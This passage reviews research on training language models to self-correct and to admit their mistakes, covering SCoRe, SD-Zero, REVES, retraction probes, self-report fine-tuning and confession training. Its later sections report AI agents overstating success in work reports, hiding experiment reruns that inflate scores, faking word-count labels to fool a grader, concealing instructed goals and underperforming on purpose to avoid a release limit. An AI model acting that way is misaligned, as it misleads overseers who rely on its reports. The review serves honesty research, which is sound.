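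To practise correcting itself, a model would have to find the fault within its own turn. It might write `results // per_page + 1`, continue with "Wait, 40 results would give an empty fifth page", and then write the right formula. A developer could build such an example from the pull request, because the reviewer's comment already explains the fault. The example would not be a faithful record, since the programmer did not notice the fault unaided, but it would show an error and its correction in the same turn, which is rare in fine-tuning data.

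However, the mistake would still be a programmer's. Tsui's fine-tuning has the same limitation, because Llama learned from another model's corrections and was then tested on errors that it had not made either. Tsui reports the number of natural errors caught only for models without this fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning helps models correct natural errors. There is reason to doubt it, because neither the inserted mistakes that Wu and colleagues used nor the fixed set of corrections in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* taught models to correct their own errors reliably.

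## Training on a model's own revisions

A developer can have the model produce revision histories instead of collecting them from people, so every mistake in them is the model's own. The model answers a problem and then revises its answer, a program checks both versions, and the model learns from the result.

A model writes each token after the ones it has already written, so its own habits determine which partial answers it has to continue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that a model can learn things it would rarely do by itself from other people's text, but has to train on its own answers to learn from the situations it actually gets into. For self-correction, those situations include its own mistakes.

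### Why a fixed set of corrections fails

The founding result is SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried the simpler approach of having Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition maths problems twice and fine-tuning it on the results. One version used real pairs of attempts in which the second corrected the first. Another paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, whether or not the model had revised one into the other.

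In the test, the model answered a problem and was then told that its solution might contain an error. This instruction was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The last two columns of the table give shares of all 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
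| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right solved this problem, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding such examples to the paired data stopped the model from making any right answer wrong or any wrong answer right.

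The paired data helped so little partly because fine-tuning changed the mistakes the model made, but the data still contained the old ones. This is why the model became better at correcting its old answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

A coding experiment shows that a benchmark could easily miss this if it tests models only on another model's errors. After fine-tuning on paired data, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of the faulty programs it was given from PaLM 2, another Google model. That was up from 47.3% before training and close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

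### Why second answers repeat the first

Generating new answers throughout training lets the model learn from the mistakes it currently makes. When the researchers tried this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not grow because the model learned to keep its first answer on the second attempt.

A model can do well on the training problems by learning to find and fix its errors, or by learning to get the first answer right and then repeat it. Both strategies can earn the same reward, but only learning to fix errors gives the model a way to correct itself on new problems. SCoRe uses two stages of training to discourage the second strategy.

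The first stage holds the first answers in place and trains the second ones. It maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β × KL(first answers now, first answers of the original model)

Here r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages any change to the first answer, so the model has to increase its reward by improving the second.

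The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out another penalty for drifting from the original model, the total reward is

r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α × [r(y₂) − r(y₁)]

The researchers recommend a value of α above 1. With α at 2, the four possible outcomes earn the following:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
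| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

One of the model's own attempts shows what earns the 3. The problem is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first answer, the model multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, then wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second answer, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, and gets 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. It never mentions that its first answer was wrong.

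The table also shows that a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a higher reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to give a wrong first answer. This doesn't seem to have happened. In maths, first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. In coding, SCoRe's first attempts solved only two fewer of the 164 problems than the original model's.

### What SCoRe gained

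In maths, SCoRe's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the original model's loss of 11.2 points. Most of that difference comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the original model did on 79 of the 500 problems and SCoRe did on 7. The number of wrong answers fixed rose only from 23 to 29, and about 85% of SCoRe's wrong first answers were still wrong after revision.

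The model learned more about fixing errors in code. On HumanEval, the share of problems where revision turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

Both parts of the method helped. The gain in maths accuracy from the first answer to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Revising was also a better use of computation than answering again from scratch. With a majority vote over 32 answers per problem, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent and by 10.5 when half were revisions.

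The models are now old, and the researchers trained them for only one round of correction. The comparison between training methods is still useful because it shows that practising on mistakes the model currently makes is necessary but not enough. It may also help explain why Wu and colleagues had so little success with inserted mistakes, even though those closely resembled the model's own.

### Keeping the revisions that worked

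He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, got better results from fine-tuning on a model's own revisions. In their method, SD-Zero, a model first answers maths or programming problems, and a program checks each answer. After a right answer, they add the sentence "Let me rephrase the above solution." After a wrong one, they add "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." The model then writes a new answer, and they keep the record only if that answer is right. About 6,000 such records were enough for the first phase.

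The loss for each record has two parts:

loss = −log p(revision | question, first answer, added sentence) − log p(first answer, added sentence, revision | question)

The first part teaches the model to revise, and the second teaches it to write the whole sequence without help, including the decision to start over. This puts a mistake and its correction in the same reply, which Tsui found is rare in ordinary fine-tuning data. The second part doesn't mask the wrong answer, but the model wrote that answer itself, so learning to produce it probably changes the model little.

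The first phase raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight maths and coding benchmarks by 7.8 points, from 49.8% to 57.6%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model by 9.2 points, from 41.1% to 50.3%. Fine-tuning the same models only on their own correct answers, with a similar amount of computation, added 4.5 and 5.6 points, so keeping the failed attempts seems to have helped.

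The models also became better at revising. On a set of competition problems, revision raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the original Qwen model and by 5.0 points after the first phase. But the added sentence indicated whether the model's first answer was right. SCoRe's test didn't include this information, so it was a harder test of self-correction.

### Fewer visible corrections

After the first phase, the models wrote long answers full of restarts. In the second phase, He and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to match another's token probabilities. Here both models start as copies of the same one. The generator sees only the question. The reviser also sees the generator's complete answer and whether it was right. For each token in that answer, the loss measures how far apart their predictions are:

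loss = Σₜ KL(generator's next-token probabilities, reviser's next-token probabilities)

In a wrong answer, most of the disagreement falls on a few tokens. In one example, the reviser disagreed with the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument and favoured those of a correct solution using coordinates. The method thus turns a single verdict of "wrong" into detailed information about where the answer went wrong. It also needs only one answer per question in this phase.

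Distillation raised the two models' averages to 60.3% and 51.5%, for total gains of 10.5 and 10.4 points. It also cut the Qwen model's answers to about half their length. Phrases such as "Wait" became more common in the first phase, then rarer during distillation as accuracy continued to rise. In one example, the earlier model makes a mistake and starts over, while the final model avoids the mistake from the beginning.

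The final model still gained 5.3 points when asked to revise, so it had kept the skill. Counting visible corrections would therefore be a poor measure of whether this kind of training had worked. The first-phase model would look better at correction than the final one, although the final one gives more right answers and revises about as well.

It is unclear how well the method would work for today's reasoning models. Their long chains of thought contain false starts that are part of a useful search, and He and colleagues point out that these are hard to tell apart from real errors. When they tried a related distillation method on a Qwen model with reasoning switched on, its maths scores fell.

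### Turning near misses into exercises

Suppose a model has three tries at the page-count function. The first version rounds down, the second adds a page even when there are exactly 40 results, and the third is right. Because the run ended well, ordinary reinforcement learning over several attempts makes all three versions more likely, including the two wrong ones. This averages out over many runs, but each run gives only a rough signal about which revision was good.

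*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes runs in which the model began with a wrong answer and reached a right one within a set number of attempts, and breaks them into separate exercises. Each answer along the way becomes a revision exercise, in which the model tries to improve it, and a verification exercise, in which the model judges whether it is right. The model trains on these alongside the original problems, and *REVES* makes a new set of exercises in every epoch, or pass through the data.

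The method rests on a simple way of splitting up the chance of success:

P(success) = Σₜ P(attempt t is needed) × P(attempt t is right)

If the first attempt has a 20% chance of being right and a revision of a wrong attempt has a 30% chance, the chance of success within two attempts is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Raising the revision's chance to 50% would raise the total to 60% without any change to the first attempt.

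The coding results follow this pattern. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The model had up to 32 tries and received the results of public tests after each attempt.

| Training | First attempt | Up to 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning over several attempts | 19.4% | 25.5% |
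| REVES | 18.9% | 29.5% |

REVES scored 6.5 points higher than the first method and 4.0 points higher than the second, although its first attempts were no better. The advantage was smaller with a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. REVES reached 50.9% on that model, and training over several attempts reached 49.5%.

These gains depend on stopping at the right attempt. On 500 competition maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.7% when it had up to 32 attempts and an answer key stopped it at the first correct one. When it had at most four attempts and stopped based on its own confidence, it scored 76.2%, slightly below the 76.8% it scored with a single attempt and below the 78.6% that the model trained on single answers reached under the same rule. On two harder sets, stopping by confidence raised REVES's scores from 14.9% to 19.6% and from 9.3% to 15.1%.

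Making the exercises once at the start worked much less well than renewing them every epoch. Once the model stops making a mistake, it learns little from an exercise about that mistake. Wei and colleagues found something similar with self-play: a model trained only to repair bugs collected from earlier runs did worse than one that kept producing new bugs. Together with the failed fine-tuning in SCoRe, these results are good evidence that corrections need to address the mistakes the model currently makes.

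The case may be stronger for agents, because an agent's mistake changes what it encounters next. He, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in *PivotOPD* and found that more than half of failed runs contained an action that took the agent further from its goal, usually early on. Guiding the agent for just a few turns after such an action could often rescue the task. They use a teacher model to train agents to avoid these mistakes and to recover from them. A programmer's commit history is unlikely to contain many of these situations, since they arise from the agent's own mistakes.

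### The cost of needless revision

A model that revises everything will spoil some right answers. If a is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and s the share of right answers it spoils, then

accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)f − as

In maths, the model trained with SCoRe got 60% of its first answers right. Revision fixed 14.5% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 2.3% of the right ones, so it helped overall. But if those two rates stayed the same while first-answer accuracy rose to 90%, revision would fix about 1.5% of all answers and spoil 2.1%, making the model slightly worse. At these rates, revision stops helping once first-answer accuracy reaches about 86%, so leaving right answers alone matters more as a model's first answers improve.

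Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, tested training for this directly. Diffusion language models, which fill in several blanks at once, usually can't change a token afterwards. Their method lets the model revise earlier tokens. In training, they take a partly blanked text and replace a few of the remaining tokens with wrong ones that the model itself considers plausible. The loss for predicting tokens then has three terms:

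loss = w₁ × loss on blanks + w₂ × loss on wrong tokens + w₃ × loss on right tokens

The third term trains the model to keep what is already right. To test it, the researchers trained a small model, with and without the term, to solve school maths problems by writing short Python programs.

| Tokens filled in per step | Accuracy, all three terms | Edits per answer | Accuracy, third term removed | Edits per answer |
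|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.97% | 0.00 | 46.55% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 45.41% | 0.63 | 38.59% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 44.05% | 1.27 | 7.51% | 2.31 |

At eight tokens per step, removing the third term cut accuracy from 44.05% to 7.51% and nearly doubled the number of edits. One wrong token can break a program, so a few bad edits could do a lot of damage.

Needless edits can't explain all of the loss. At one token per step, the model without the third term averaged 0.06 edits per answer. At most 6% of its answers therefore contained an edit, but its accuracy fell by 8.4 points. At four tokens per step, it made fewer edits than the full model and still did worse. Practice at predicting correct tokens probably also helps the model fill in blanks.

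The timing of revision also affected accuracy. In another comparison, the model solved 19.0% of the problems without revision and 26.5% when it could revise at any time. It solved 28.4% when it could revise only after 60% of the answer was in place, and 30.6% when it could revise only after 90% was. Early in the process, there may be too little of the program to determine whether a token is wrong.

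These results come from a small, unusual model, but they match what happened to Gemini when its fine-tuning data contained only successful corrections. Ordinary commit data has the same weakness, because every commit changes something.

### What a model's own history lacks

All of these methods for learning from revised answers need a checker during training. SCoRe and SD-Zero compare answers with a key or run tests, and REVES does the same to decide which runs to keep. This works for maths and code, but most prose has no such check. Human revision histories cover prose too because a person has already made the judgement, though sometimes wrongly. He et al. regard extending their method to areas without a reliable checker as an open problem.

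A model's own history also contains no human reasons. SD-Zero adds the same sentence after every wrong answer, whereas a reviewer who comments that 40 results now produce an empty fifth page identifies the case that fails and what is wrong with it. The model may work out a reason during its revision, but only the final answer is checked, so a revision that explains the error falsely would still pass if its answer was right.

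The model's existing ability also limits what it can learn from its own revisions. SD-Zero discards revisions that fail, and REVES discards runs that never reach a right answer, so neither collects examples of corrections that the model can't yet make. This limit can rise as the model improves. When He and colleagues replaced the reviser with the improved model and continued training, accuracy on one set of maths problems rose by at least another 3 points. But if a model never solves a kind of problem, it can't learn how from its own records, though it might from a programmer's repair.

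### Combining human histories with a model's own

Because the two kinds of data have complementary strengths, a developer could first train a model on human histories, to teach it a wide range of repairs and reasons, and then have it practise correcting its own mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured whether this improves self-correction. A direct test would train models on the second stage with and without the first, then count how many of their own wrong answers they fixed and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

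Some projects have used both stages without making that comparison. Yang and colleagues midtrained their model on pull requests and later used reinforcement learning with test results. They compared versions midtrained on 50, 100 and about 150 billion tokens and found that more midtraining led to better patches. But they measured this after light fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, not after reinforcement learning, which may have changed the size of the benefit. Singhal and colleagues report only one short run of reinforcement learning after midtraining. Clear gains were hard to get with their smaller model, and the larger one needed too much computation.

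The closest tested combination of revision histories and training on a model's own revisions is the self-play system of Wei and colleagues. They compared a version that created bugs only by deleting code with one that also undid past changes from the git history. The version with the history resolved the most real issues, which they attribute to more realistic and varied bugs, though they describe the differences between their ways of making bugs as subtle. They tested how well the model repaired code in a repository rather than how well it corrected its own answers. They also used the history only as a source of bugs, so the model never had to learn from the reasons people had recorded for their changes.

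When users of writing and coding assistants edit a model's response, they produce another kind of combined record, which pairs the model's own mistakes with human corrections. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses how to learn from logs of these edits, for example by training the model to imitate the edited version or to prefer it to the original. Both approaches teach the model to write a better first response, which would reduce users' editing but gives the model no practice at revising. A developer could instead train the model to turn its original response into the user's version. The developer would need to replace the logs regularly, though, because they record the mistakes of whichever version of the model users had at the time.

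## Acknowledging earlier mistakes

A model can make a silent repair, correcting a mistake without admitting that it made one. In the remainder problem from the previous section, the model trained with SCoRe replaced its wrong answer with the right one and never mentioned the first. To acknowledge the mistake, it could have added something like "My first answer was wrong, because I divided 192 by 7 incorrectly." A model can also acknowledge a mistake it can't repair, by truthfully saying that its answer is wrong.

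A silent repair is enough for someone who only wants the right answer, but someone who has already relied on the wrong one also needs to know about the mistake. If a website has used the faulty page-count function for a month, nobody will learn from the corrected line alone that a month of searches left out results.

### What the notes in a history admit

Revision histories contain some acknowledgments, but the notes that people leave differ a great deal in how much they admit. These invented examples show the range:

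| Commit message | Edit summary | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Update pagination" | "copyedit" | Roughly what kind of change it was |
| "Count the partly filled last page" | "year of death" | What changed, though not clearly that the old version was wrong |
| "Fix page count, which dropped the last page" | "obituary gives 1949, not 1945" | What was wrong |
| "Fix the rounding error I added on Monday" | "I misread the obituary earlier" | What was wrong and who got it wrong |

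Only the notes in the last row are full acknowledgments. They are probably rare, because notes are supposed to describe the document rather than its author, and because the person who fixes a fault often didn't cause it. No study seems to have counted them in git or on Wikipedia.

Many commit messages give no reason for the change, and a message that gives no reason for a fix will seldom explain what was wrong. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found quality problems in about 44% of the messages in five open-source projects. The most common problem was a missing reason for the change, which affected 28% of messages. In *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier rated 90% of 5,000 random GitHub messages as low quality, and 55% as low quality because they lacked context, such as the bug report behind a change. Even when developers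 give a reason, they may not admit a mistake.

Filtering probably removes many of the admissions of error that do exist. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only messages that begin with a command and refer to nothing outside the commit, so "I broke this on Monday" would fail both tests. *RewriteLM* replaced every edit summary with a new instruction, and several projects discard reverts.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on edit histories makes a model more likely to admit its own mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from studies of when models admit mistakes, and from attempts to train them directly to do so.

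### Why a clean record can mislead

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show what an acknowledgment can add. Their agents filled in grids, for example by choosing the meals for a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, edited each run's log in different ways, and had another model, either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, continue from each version. The saved value stayed wrong in every version. The table shows how many of the next few unresolved squares, usually including the faulty one, held the right value at the end.

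| Version of the log | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| The faulty step rewritten as though the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| An added note with no useful information | 51% |
| An added note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |

Both the rewritten step and the informative note contain the right value, so a model that just copied the value should have done well with either. The model did worse with the rewritten log than with the original, presumably because the rewritten log made the problem look solved.

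However, the two edits differ in more than honesty. The note comes in a user's message and leaves the error visible, while the rewritten step appears to be the agent's own. The rewritten log is also worse than a silent repair, because the error was never fixed. In a second set of tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a change to a database had really happened. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change had been made, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. A log showing no errors therefore seems to do harm mainly when it is false.

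*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends marking a withdrawn claim as withdrawn instead of quietly editing the number. It argues that human readers can trust the remaining claims more if they can see that some claims failed a check. This advice is based on experience, and the guide does not measure the effect.

### Answers that models fail to withdraw

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia study what they call retraction, in which a model acknowledges immediately after answering that its answer was wrong, whether or not it gives a better one. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They then had the model continue writing from the end of its answer to see whether it would take the answer back.

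The test included a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for example by giving a different birthplace for Clinton. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed to retract every wrong answer in the test. On questions like the one about Clinton, Llama retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On a second set, which asked for the famous child of a little-known parent, Llama retracted 15%, Olmo 2% and Qwen 3%.

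Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The models might internally represent their wrong answers as right when writing them, or represent them as wrong and give them anyway. To distinguish between these, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. They trained it to separate right from wrong answers to 2,400 unrelated questions, then applied it at the end of each answer in the test.

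The probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe measures the model's momentary belief, which can conflict with what the same model says when asked separately. "Belief" is an interpretation, since the probe detects a pattern that usually accompanies wrong answers elsewhere.

To test whether the pattern causes retraction, they steered the models as Tsui did, shifting their internal numbers along a direction. Their direction, v, is the average of these numbers after right answers to the unrelated questions minus the average after wrong ones, and they applied it only at the last token of each new answer. Adding v nearly eliminated retraction in all three models, while subtracting it made them retract over 70% of all their answers, including right ones. The table shows how this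 and other changes affected Llama on the first set of questions, where about half of the answers were wrong.

| Version of Llama | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 90% |
| "is" added after the answer | 57% | 83% |
| "is" added, steered towards "wrong" | 97% | 50% |
| Steered only where a separate probe judged the answer wrong | 74% | 81% |
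| Fine-tuned to retract | 85% | 78% |

Steering every answer towards "wrong" made Llama retract right and wrong answers about equally often, so the extra retractions were of little use for telling which answers were wrong.

The second row resembles Tsui's finding about "Wait". Llama normally stopped right after giving its answer 74% of the time. Adding "is" prevented this without hinting at an error, yet retractions more than doubled. The added word made no difference on the second set of questions, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation.

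Yang and Jia fine-tuned the model by adding "is the correct answer" to its right answers and "is not the correct answer" to its wrong ones. Afterwards, the original probe matched the truth more closely, which suggests that the model had learned to judge its answers better as well as use a new phrase. But they tested the model on the same kinds of questions it had trained on. The training data also included right answers to leave alone, which commits lack, and every answer was the model's own. The study did not include reasoning models, which often retract statements partway through a response.

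### Mistakes missing from agents' reports

When an agent finishes a job, its report may be the only account anyone reads. A mistake can be missing from the report because the agent never noticed it, or because the agent noticed it and left it out.

Unnoticed mistakes are very common in long coding tasks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features in stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code without being told whether the earlier stages had passed their tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Training an agent to be more candid would not help in these cases, because the agent doesn't know it made a mistake.

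*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added some code and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after that, and found that its code discarded every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment.

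That case comes from a separate collection of claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims that Yang, He and colleagues could classify, 69% overstated success. The collection shows that agents can acknowledge mistakes when someone points them out. It can't show how often they do so unprompted, because the researchers selected only cases in which a user had challenged the agent.

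Epoch AI found mistakes in which the model had the relevant information but left it out of its write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method. When they made little progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance. The logs show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

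The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue. They are also unsure whether the inflated scores came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. A reader who checked each sentence for false statements could miss the problem, because it lay largely in what the write-ups omitted.

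### Training a model to err and then admit it

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to directly teach models to admit mistakes, using a method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short dialogues from each, 770 in total. In one pair, a user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury. The assistant correctly answers "necrosis" in one dialogue and wrongly answers "apoptosis" in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

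The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it answered falsely 39% of the time, and 96% of the time it correctly judged whether its answer had been true.

The effect extended well beyond school questions. Li and colleagues gave the model long tasks with a goal it was instructed to conceal, such as booking every visitor on one expensive airline. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 denied having such a goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and often gave some or all of the details, but it still pursued the goal as often as before. It also became less obedient to its developers' instructions in general, which may partly explain the result, since honesty in this test required disobeying an instruction.

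The most relevant experiment for revision histories uses a loss mask. The training loss for one dialogue is

loss = −w log p(answer | question) − log p(admission | question, answer, follow-up question)

In the main version, w is 1. Li and colleagues also trained a version with w at 0, so the model read the wrong answer but did not learn to write it. The wider honesty largely disappeared. This model detected far fewer hidden goals on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of the four. Part of the effect returned when they added an instruction to give a false answer, which made the error more like something the model would write.

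A human edit history most resembles the version that failed, because the mistake is already in the text, someone else made it, and a developer may well mask it during training. On this evidence, a model trained on thousands of notes about other people's mistakes may learn little about admitting its own.

However, there is a good objection to this reading. Before any of this training, GPT-4.1 already answered the follow-up question correctly 99% of the time, so practice at it could not make the model much more honest. But when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the wrong answers, without the admissions, the figure fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Learning to give false answers had damaged the model's honesty about them, and learning the admissions then repaired it. Honesty training may work only in situations where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. If so, masked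 errors fail because they create no such situation, and the source of the errors matters less.

On this account, edit histories would still seem unpromising for teaching a model to admit mistakes. A model has no particular reason to deny that a stranger's function wrongly rounds down, so reading the correction gives it little practice at resisting the temptation to deny a fault.

Li and colleagues also tested whether admissions should follow the truth or what the model takes to be true. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false largely eliminated the wider honesty, while training it to call the answer true restored much of the effect. This fits the retraction study, in which models withdrew only what they internally registered as wrong. Turning a programmer's correction into a first-person admission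 might likewise fail to produce wider honesty if the model can't detect the error in the code.

### Whose mistakes the model admits

Teaching a model to give false answers is a drawback if people will use the model. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They asked it a large set of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained one model to admit wrong answers from those attempts and another to admit wrong options that GPT-4.1 had never chosen. The questions and wording were otherwise the same.

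Training on unfamiliar wrong answers produced honesty that transferred much better. In one test, the researchers put an answer into the model's turn, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. They subtracted how often the model rejected right answers from how often it rejected wrong ones. The difference was 48 points for the model trained on unfamiliar answers and 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes, which was no better than the original GPT-4.1. The gap between the two trained models was even larger on tasks with a hidden goal.

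The model trained on unfamiliar answers also became much less accurate. It was wrong 48% of the time on factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues give the original model's error rate as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another, so training on its own mistakes added either about 11 points of error or about 2, depending on which figure is right.

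The two studies seem to contradict each other because they use the term "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues credit their success to on-policy mistakes, by which they mean mistakes the model learns to write, even though the wrong answers came from outside. The follow-up found that "off-policy" mistakes worked better, but it counts a mistake as on-policy only if the model was already giving that answer before the training.

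| Version | Label in the study | Source of the wrong answer | Does the model learn to write it? | Honesty about hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | On-policy | Outside | Yes | Strong |
| Original, admissions only | Off-policy | Outside | No | Largely lost |
| Follow-up, unfamiliar answers | Off-policy | Outside | Apparently yes | Strong |
| Follow-up, the model's own answers | On-policy | The model | Apparently yes | Weaker |

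The first and third rows describe nearly the same method under opposite names. Chaurasia and colleagues don't state which turns counted towards the loss in their versions, but they say that the method trains the model to lie in the first turn and fails without this training. A rise to 48% errors would also be hard to explain without it.

It is less clear why a model's own mistakes worked worse. The researchers suspected that the model treated its own mistakes as true, so acknowledging them did not register as an admission. But mistakes it made only occasionally gave the same result as ones it made most of the time. The objection described above offers another explanation, which nobody has tested. Training a model to give answers it would never have chosen teaches it to say things it can tell are false, which gives the honesty training more dishonesty to correct.

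The result also depends on what the model is supposed to admit. A hidden goal is written in the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to discover anything. When Chaurasia and colleagues showed the models the kind of factual mistakes GPT-4.1 really makes, the one trained on its own mistakes disowned 47% of them and the other 27%. Both rejected 89% of unfamiliar wrong answers. For ordinary factual errors, as for self-correction, practice on the model's own mistakes worked better. All of these results come from one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

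### A report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) takes a different approach, in which the admission is separate from the answer. It describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

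Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, which could fool an automatic grader. In its confession, the model then admitted that it had not met the requirement.

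Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model should not learn to deceive the second grader too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training on the main reward will favour the trick. Now suppose that a false denial would also fool the confession's grader half the time. If q is the chance that the grader accepts a truthful admission, honesty pays better whenever

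q > 0.5

They expect q to be high because a model that has used a trick can point to it, and checking one specific fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

An experiment supports this. Researchers used the same weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions on tasks with word limits like the one above. As training continued, the main answers fooled the grader more often, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's violations.

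OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It defines this as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then fails to confess, so the rate is a share of all cases, not just of violations. If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations, or 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

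Nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. The argument about rewards predicts this, since a model can't present evidence of a fault it doesn't know about. A model that wrote the page-count function without considering a partly filled page could report in good faith that the function met every requirement. Confessions therefore help with the kind of omission Epoch AI found in its research test, but do much less about the unnoticed errors in *FeatureArc*.

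In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to confess that it had failed an objective, rather than say it was unsure whether the bad behaviour had occurred. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would stop its release and sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

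These results leave open how much the training improved honesty. The tests give the model a reason to misbehave in its answer, but no obvious reason to lie in its confession. A move from "unsure" to a plain admission may mean that the model now examines its answer more thoroughly, which is useful but different from telling the truth where it would once have lied. A better test would use situations where the model gives false confessions before training, and check whether it gives true ones afterward. Researchers could also ask for the same report as an ordinary reply to a user, to see whether a separate confession makes any difference.

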